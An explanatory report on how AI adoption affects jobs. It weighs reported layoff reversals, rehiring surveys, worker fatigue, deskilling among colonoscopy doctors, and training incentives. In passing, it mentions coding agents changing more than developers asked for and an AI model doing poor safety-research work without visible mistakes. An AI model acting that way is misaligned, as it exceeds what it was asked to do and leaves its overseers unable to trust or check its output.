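In the summer of 2026, several news sites reported that Ford had dismissed engineers, replaced them with AI and then had to rehire them. Their headlines included *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* (Tom's Guide) and *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026). The Bloomberg report that started the story does not quote Ford's executives saying this.

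SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers* reprints that report, based on a June 24 call with journalists. Chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly thought it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product. Over three years, Ford had hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees and others from suppliers.

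Poon also said that many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. But he was vague about why, as The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) points out.

At the time, Ford gave reasons other than AI for its job cuts. When it cut 3,000 jobs in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, its leaders blamed uncompetitive costs, as Fortune (2022) reported. In June 2023 it dismissed several hundred more people, mostly engineers, while cutting costs during its move to electric vehicles, according to Michigan Public (2023). Some of the 350 may have lost their jobs in those rounds, while others may have retired or resigned.

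Some of the specialists may never have left Ford. In a later statement, printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, the company said it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Anywhere from zero to a few hundred engineers could therefore have lost their jobs to AI and then come back.

The timing doesn't fit the popular version well either. Bradley links Ford's quality problems to an AI rollout, including 900 cameras, that the company described to investors in late 2025. By then Ford had been hiring veterans for about two years.

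The veterans now train junior staff, reprogram AI tools and run compulsory weekly design reviews. Ford has also kept the cameras, with more than 1,000 in 33 plants to detect faults such as loose hose connections, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). When the system detects a fault, it alerts a worker, who fixes it before the part moves on.

Ford's quality has improved on at least one measure, JD Power's survey of problems in the first 90 days of ownership. Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026, with owners reporting 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before. The veterans probably helped, but Ford (2026) also credits a reorganization, closer work with suppliers and the replacement of about two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing. Infotainment, which depends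 heavily on software, improved most, and Ford had separately overhauled its software testing.

Ford's recall record looks much worse, with 51 recalls by late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, reasonably, since they often involve cars Ford designed years ago. Ford is a good example of a company that undervalued what its experienced engineers knew, but it's weak evidence that AI layoffs backfire.

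### Klarna's reversal was mostly talk

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, launched an AI customer service agent built with OpenAI. Within weeks, Klarna said the agent was handling two-thirds of its chats and doing the work of 700 full-time people. Fortune (2024) reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that conversations lasted two minutes instead of 11.

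In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Many people took this as an admission that replacing staff with AI had failed.

Klarna's actions were much more modest. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which reprints the interview, says that the company was testing a new kind of remote, flexible job with just two agents. Klarna hoped that people like them would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents. Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's own workforce to keep shrinking, from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance service agents.

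The AI agent's role then grew. By November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, Siemiatkowski told investors. By 2026 it was handling 80% of chats, according to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026).

Sources disagree about how Klarna reduced its staff. Customer Experience Dive says the company laid off workers when it introduced the agent, while Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* says it relied on a hiring freeze and people leaving. The numbers fit the second account. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski puts natural attrition at about 20% a year. A company that loses 20% of its staff each year and replaces nobody shrinks by about 49% in three years (1 − 0.8³), and Klarna reported a 49% fall in headcount between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Over the same period, its revenue rose 104% and its operating expenses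 fell 8%.

These figures don't show how much of the reduction was due to AI. Klarna had already laid off about a tenth of its staff to cut costs in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it might have kept shrinking without AI.

Klarna's AI also probably did a smaller share of the work than its two-thirds share of chats suggests. If those chats were the work of 700 agents, another 350 could have handled the rest, provided the chats were similar. Yet more than a year later, Klarna was still using a few thousand outsourced agents. If there were 2,000, the AI was doing about a quarter of the total work. Some agents may have been part-time or answering phone calls, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the AI mostly handled short, easy chats. That would also explain much of the difference between two minutes and 11.

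Klarna says customers are about as satisfied with the AI as with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the AI couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both can be true, because a few badly handled problems barely change an average made up mostly of easy ones. A fair comparison would need both to handle similar chats, as in the Taobao trial, where customers rated the AI agent clearly lower than human agents.

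The evidence on cost is better. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations per active user fell by about 10% between the third quarter of 2024 and the same quarter of 2025. Total spending rose by 19%, from $42 million to $50 million, but the number of active users grew by 32%. Klarna also reported that customer service costs per transaction fell from $0.32 to $0.19 between early 2023 and early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive. The AI can't explain all of that drop, because it didn't exist for the first year of that period.

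Leggett suspects that Klarna's September 2025 stock market listing influenced how it presented its savings. Nearly all the figures come from the company, which had good reason to look efficient. If they are roughly right, replacing workers with AI continued to work for Klarna, though it had to change its approach to harder questions.

### A bank that cut too early, and IBM's HR department

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, admitted it hadn't properly considered the needs of the business, and apologized.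 The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. If a worker takes 30 calls a day, that is the work of about 13 people. This is the best-documented of the four reversals, because the employer admitted the mistake and the union had contested its account. But it involved a tiny share of the bank's tens of thousands of employees, and it doesn't show that the voice bot was bad at answering calls.

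IBM's automation of HR has lasted longer. Its system, AskHR, answers employees' questions and handles tasks such as employment letters, and IBM says it resolves 94% of common requests without a person. In May 2023 chief executive Arvind Krishna said AI could replace about 7,800 back-office jobs over five years, and IBM would slow or pause hiring for such roles. Two years later he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had replaced a couple of hundred HR workers. He said total employment had gone up because the savings let IBM hire more programmers and salespeople. In February 2026 the company said it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year.

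IBM's figure of 7,800 was a forecast, and the new jobs were mostly in other kinds of work, so this wasn't a reversal. Some articles have merged these statements into a story that IBM dismissed 8,000 people and then had to rehire them. HR workers who lost their jobs didn't necessarily get the new ones. IBM sells AI to other companies, so it has a reason to describe its own use favorably, and a 94% resolution rate doesn't show how many answers were right. But HR questions suit this kind of automation, since many have a standard answer and an employee with an unusual problem can still ask a person.

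### What the rehiring surveys measure

A survey that the talent assessment company SHL paid for and published in October 2026 seems to show that reversals are very common. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), 19% of American respondents and 13% of British ones said that they had lost their job because of AI and that the same employer had then asked them back. The research firm Propeller Insights questioned 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, about half in each country.

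The American figure is hard to believe. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, and 19% of them is roughly 30 million, but employers there lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in a typical year for all reasons. Some respondents must have understood the question loosely, perhaps counting a changed role or a rumor about AI, or the online sample was unrepresentative.

Even an accurate answer to SHL's survey wouldn't show how often companies reverse AI layoffs. If 40 of 1,000 workers lost their jobs to AI and their employers asked ten of them back, that would be 1% of workers but 25% of layoffs. The survey also left out everyone who was still unemployed, the group least likely to have had an offer. Being asked back doesn't mean being rehired, though only 8% of the workers whom AI had replaced said they would refuse to return under any circumstances. SHL sells tools for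 assessing employees, so it benefits if companies conclude they misjudged the people they dismissed.

TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* describes a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by the recruitment company Robert Half. About 29% of the companies had rehired people for roles they had eliminated. A company that dismissed 500 people and rehired three counts the same as one that rehired all 500. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, but the reasons its respondents gave are plausible. About 40% said AI couldn't replace institutional knowledge, and 38% had underestimated how much human quality control they would need.

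The research firm Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they laid off because of AI. Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse about half of such layoffs, often by using cheaper workers abroad. Neither forecast is a count of actual rehires, though people often quote such forecasts alongside these surveys as if they were findings. In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount while adopting AI.

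Employment records are better evidence. Visier, a software company, analyzed 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that about 5% of laid-off workers returned to their old employer. Rehiring was rising, according to TechSpot's account of the analysis. The 5% figure is a share of layoffs, which is the right measure, but it covers layoffs for every reason, not just AI, and the data stop in 2025.

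### Did AI cause the layoffs that companies blame on it?

When a company cuts jobs "because of AI", an AI system may already do the work, managers may expect one to do it soon, or the company may need the money to pay for AI. AI has replaced the worker only in the first case. A company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work may find, as Commonwealth Bank did, that it still needs people to do it.

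Executives have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI whatever the actual cause. AI sounds better to investors than falling sales or having hired too many people. Investors took Klarna's announcement that AI was doing the work of 700 agents so seriously that shares in Teleperformance, a call center company, fell sharply. Managers can also come under pressure from above. According to SmarterArticles, a Gartner analyst said that more than half of Gartner's large corporate clients had been given a target for savings from AI. A manager with such a target has a reason to count any job cut toward it.

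Companies also have incentives to keep quiet about AI's role in job cuts. Blaming AI can anger staff, unions and customers, and makes people ask whether the AI works. Both kinds of incentive affect what companies disclose, so the available disclosures don't provide a reliable count of job cuts due to AI.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. In 2025 they cited AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million cuts, or less than 5%. The count relies on employers' own explanations, and it leaves out small cuts they didn't announce and jobs they didn't refill after someone resigned, which is how Klarna made most of its reductions.

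Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting large layoffs has included a box for technological innovation or automation. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed the form, including Amazon, had ticked it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, but companies also gain nothing by ticking the box.

Records from the team that lost the jobs would be better evidence of whether AI replaced the workers. If it did, AI should be handling cases that those workers used to handle, and the remaining staff shouldn't be working longer hours or sending the cases to contractors. Companies have these records but rarely publish them.

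### Why some cuts lasted and others didn't

Companies that changed course had usually overestimated how much of a job the AI could do. Ford's design requirements didn't contain everything its veterans had learned from earlier cars. Klarna's AI could answer routine questions, but some customers with complicated problems still needed a person. Commonwealth Bank counted on a drop in calls that, according to the union, never happened. A trial with a smaller team would probably have exposed the mistake before the bank gave anyone notice.

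IBM and Klarna automated routine questions and kept people for the rest. Klarna also shrank gradually, which gave it time to notice problems, although its chief executive still thinks it went too far. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially when two of them have so little documentation of the quality of the work.

Newspapers also report a very unrepresentative selection of cases, because a company that has to ask its former employees to return makes a better story than one that saves 5% on invoice processing. Suppose 1,000 companies replace some staff with AI and 100 regret it. If reporters write about 30 of the failures and 10 of the 900 successes, failures will make up three-quarters of the published cases but only a tenth of all cases.

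Companies bias the record in the other direction by announcing their savings but rehiring quietly. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the number of published reversals doesn't measure how often replacing staff with AI fails.

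## Job quality and skills of the workers who remain

Most people keep their jobs when a firm adopts AI, but their work changes, and so does what they learn from it. These changes depend largely on whether they use an AI assistant or supervise an AI agent. The AI assistant used in technical support made the job more pleasant, while people who took over chats from Taobao's agent often had to deal with angry customers.

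### Working with an assistant

Workers with AI tools can end up working more, even when nobody asks them to. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them, according to ITPro.

Ye watched people work, sat in on meetings and did more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school about three changes. People took on tasks that used to belong to someone else. Information Age reports, for example, that product managers began writing code. People also sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their breaks disappeared. And they kept several pieces of work going at once, with AI running in the background.

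Employees often enjoyed this at the time. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye fears that managers will come to expect the extra effort.

The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the extra work AI caused. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the heavier workload led to burnout and made the workplace less efficient in the long run. Ye's own account is more cautious, describing worse judgment and more errors as risks.

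Longer hours can also make AI look more productive than it is. Suppose a salaried employee finishes 15% more work each week with AI, but works 44 hours instead of 40. Output per hour has risen by only 4.5%, and pay per hour has fallen by 9%. A bonus for meeting an output target could make up the difference until managers raise the target.

An AI assistant may also make the rest of the job duller. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments that Suqing Wu and co-authors ran with about 3,500 people. Participants did a work task such as drafting an email or a performance review, some with ChatGPT and some without, and then did a different task without AI.

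According to the researchers' own account in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, ChatGPT improved the work on the first task. But when people who had used it moved on to the second task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked alone on both tasks changed little.

The researchers think AI takes away the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. They also found that people felt less in control while using ChatGPT, but their sense of control recovered on the second task, when the boredom appeared, so loss of control can't fully explain the boredom. Writing an email without AI may seem tedious after watching ChatGPT do something similar in seconds. Two short tasks can't show whether the effect lasts for months, or what happens in a job where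 AI helps with everything.

### Supervising agents

An AI agent can make a job harder by taking the easy cases. Suppose a support worker spends two minutes on a password reset and 12 on a complaint, and handles 60 resets and 25 complaints in a seven-hour day. If an agent takes all the resets and the firm fills the spare time with more complaints, the worker handles 35 complaints in the same hours, 40% more than before, with no easy cases in between.

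Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Developers had to step in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose a poor approach or changed more than they had asked for.

Some developers saved effort in ways that weaken oversight. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The sample isn't representative, and online surveys about AI now also attract rushed or apparently AI-written answers. The researchers threw out most of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast, and one because it contained an answer that began "A strong survey response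 would be:".

A larger Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 full-time American workers covers other occupations (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*). Workers whose use of AI needed more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and lower productivity with four or more.

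In a survey reported in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced "brain fry", defined as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI too much. Among those who had, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others.

These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the fatigue. The question named AI as the cause, so respondents had to decide for themselves why they were tired. People in demanding jobs may also use more AI tools and be more likely to quit for other reasons. BCG sells advice on introducing AI, which gives it a reason to find problems that better management can solve.

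Still, the survey suggests that the amount of checking matters more than whether the AI is an assistant or an agent. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting AI-written text as an example of high oversight, and an agent that completes administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. So an assistant that produces long drafts could be more tiring than an agent that files expenses. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, but using AI to replace repetitive tasks could reduce the fatigue.

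Workers' control over their work probably affects job quality too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) counts control over how and when to do a task as part of a good oversight job. In the developer survey, the freedom people gave their agents varied far more between people than between types of work, so a firm that required everyone to give agents the same level of freedom would overrule many of its staff.

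*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in the early stages of creative work can reduce their satisfaction and worsen the result. The harm may be greater for stronger writers. A firm that lets AI write the first draft and has its best writers tidy it up could end up with less satisfied writers and worse writing.

### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

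Workers may also lose skills they no longer use. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, they switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after:

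| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points. The data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

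But the clinics' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

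The result for days with AI also raises doubts. In randomized trials, AI increases the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points on average. In this study, doctors found slightly fewer adenomas with AI than they had previously found without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Either using AI weakened the doctors' skills so much that its help no longer made up for the loss, or something else lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues lean toward the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. The second seems at least as likely, given the increase in patients.

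Much of the fall also came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The other 14 doctors' rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points. Chance may have pushed their earlier rate, which was well above average, higher than usual, so some of their decline may have been a return to their normal level.

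Even if AI did cause the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose their skill in three months. They may instead have got used to having help and looked less carefully when the AI was off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

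A Norwegian trial suggests that any harm is small or temporary. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
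|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did clearly better or worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so doctors may go back to looking carefully once they know they won't have AI's help.

The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors would still fit the data. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the third phase, and that practice could hide some harm.

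### Learning a new skill with AI

Losing a skill is a different problem from never acquiring it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

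The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, while those without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check an AI's work.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The experiment therefore shows how AI affects programmers learning a new tool rather than beginners learning to program. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so their scores may not predict what they would remember months later. The result is more believable because Anthropic sells coding tools and had no commercial reason to want it.

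Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve people let the AI write or fix the code, and they averaged about 33%. Another 12 asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged about 69%, as high as the group without AI. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. A firm could test whether the approach itself matters by randomly giving some trainees an assistant that explains but doesn't write the code.

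AI can also teach people by showing them what to look for. Technical support workers seem to have learned from their AI assistant, since they stayed faster when it broke down. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently. That study used past records and covered only six doctors.

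Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after their clinic introduced AI, and the best doctors improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors may also improve over three years through ordinary experience.

In the examples where workers seem to learn from AI, the AI flags a possible growth or suggests a reply, and the worker then examines the growth or sees how the customer reacts. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution can skip that second step, and an agent that does the whole task removes it.

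### Why firms may train too few people

The routine work that juniors do has traditionally funded their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has to pay for the training another way, and it may not want to because a rival can hire the lawyer afterwards. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem long before AI.

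Suppose training a junior takes $40,000 of senior employees' time and makes the junior worth $60,000 more to whichever firm employs them, but half of juniors leave once trained. The firm can expect to get back only $30,000, so it trains juniors only if their routine work also earns it at least $10,000 more than their wages. If AI takes over that work, the firm stops training, even though each trained junior would have been worth $20,000 more to the industry than the training cost.

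Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model training as a bargain between a master and an apprentice. The apprentice accepts less pay than their work is worth in return for learning the trade (Rayo, Kellogg Insight, 2026). AI does the apprentice's menial tasks, so the apprentice has less to offer in exchange for training. But it may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which makes training more valuable.

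AI's effect on apprenticeships depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the value of a trained graduate working with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, training gets shorter because the master has less to teach that AI can't already do, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships.

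For example, if AI alone produces legal work worth $50,000 a year and a trained lawyer with AI produces $200,000, the ratio is 4. If AI then improves so that it produces $100,000 alone and the lawyer with AI produces $240,000, the lawyer is more productive, but the ratio has fallen to 2.4 and the apprenticeship is at risk.

A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* keeps the threshold of 2.72 but compares the graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. That number depends on the model's assumptions, so it isn't a sound basis for a law firm's hiring decisions. The more useful prediction is that training is most at risk where AI nearly matches experts, and safest where experts with AI still far outperform AI alone.

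*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that training can also get worse without any loss of junior jobs. In its model, each novice works for one expert and becomes as skilled as that expert. The knowledge is tacit, meaning people can't fully write it down and have to learn it by working together.

Suppose the best lawyer in a city employs ten juniors, and AI takes over half their work. Five of them move to a mediocre firm that could never attract such good juniors before. The city has as many junior jobs as it did, but only five people instead of ten learn from its best lawyer. A generation later, those five are training juniors of their own, so good practice continues to spread more slowly. The five who moved would have paid to stay out of their future earnings, but they have no savings, can't use their knowledge as collateral for a loan and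 can't take a wage below zero.

AI could also have the opposite effect if it saves the best lawyer enough of her own time that she can take on twice as many cases and keep all ten juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of junior places better, but says there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go.

The model also leaves out the possibility that AI itself spreads expertise, as the technical support assistant did. But AI can spread only knowledge that appears in the records it learns from, and some of what Ford's veterans knew did not appear in such records.

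### From missing juniors to missing supervisors

Cutting junior jobs can eventually make AI less safe to use, because the people who later supervise it won't have learned the work by doing it. Bainbridge warned of the same problem in control rooms. Payroll data suggest that many firms are now hiring fewer juniors, and these firms may not notice the problem for years.

Suppose a firm has 20 experienced reviewers and loses 10% of them each year, and a junior takes eight years to become one. If the firm stops hiring juniors, it won't notice a shortage for eight years, because people already in training will replace those who leave. If it then starts hiring again, only about nine experienced reviewers will be left by the time the new juniors are trained. The firm could hire experienced reviewers from its rivals, but not if those rivals had stopped training people too.

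Firms might not need those reviewers in 16 years, because AI could become reliable enough to need very little checking, or get better at checking other AI. But a firm can't tell today whether that will happen, and it can't quickly replace the experts if it guesses wrong. It would need them most when an AI does poor work without making visible mistakes, as OpenAI's model did in safety research.

### What firms and workers have tried

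*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between supervising AI and doing the work themselves, sharing long supervision jobs in shifts, and dropping output targets that discourage careful checking. These suggestions are untested.

The Polish clinics accidentally tested rotation by alternating between days with and without AI. Detection still fell on the days without it, so if AI caused the drop, alternating days didn't prevent it. The Norwegian doctors did about as well as before in a long period without AI. Longer stretches of unaided work might therefore be better, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

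Rotation could also make the work less enjoyable, since people in the ChatGPT experiments were bored when they went back to working alone. The researchers suggest doing demanding solo work first and AI-assisted work later in the day. They didn't test this order, and employees would still go from AI-assisted work back to solo work the next morning.

Protected practice, meaning regular time to work without AI, reduces output by less than the share of hours it takes up, because people still produce work during that time. If an assistant raises output by 15%, four unaided hours in a 40-hour week reduce a worker's total output by only 1.3%. The loss is larger with an agent. If supervising a case takes one minute and doing it by hand takes six, the same four hours reduce the number of cases completed by about 8%. That loss may still be reasonable if it keeps reviewers able to do the job.

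Managers can also limit the intensity of the work. Ye suggests saving up non-urgent AI output instead of reacting to it immediately, and pausing before major decisions. In the BCG survey, workers whose managers gave them training and support with AI reported less brain fry, though staff with good managers may be less exhausted for other reasons.

Training posts are harder for a single firm to provide because rivals can poach the workers it trains. IBM's plan to triple entry-level hiring in the United States shows that some large employers still see a benefit in hiring juniors. Where employers don't, a levy can help. Britain has charged large employers a training levy since 2017, and they can spend the money on apprenticeships. A firm that trains no one still pays the levy, so it saves less by leaving training to its rivals.

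Worker representatives have mostly bargained over control and information. Under the 2023 Hollywood writers' contract, studios can't force writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive came from AI. In Germany, employers can introduce software that can monitor staff only if the works council, which employees elect, agrees or an arbitration panel rules that they can. This covers many AI tools, because they record what each worker does. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI can bring in an outside expert.

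The EU's AI Act requires less. It will oblige employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI on them, but not to get their consent.

Consultation can improve the decision itself if employees know something that managers don't. Commonwealth Bank, for example, might not have announced the job cuts it later withdrew if it had first asked its staff whether call volumes were really falling.
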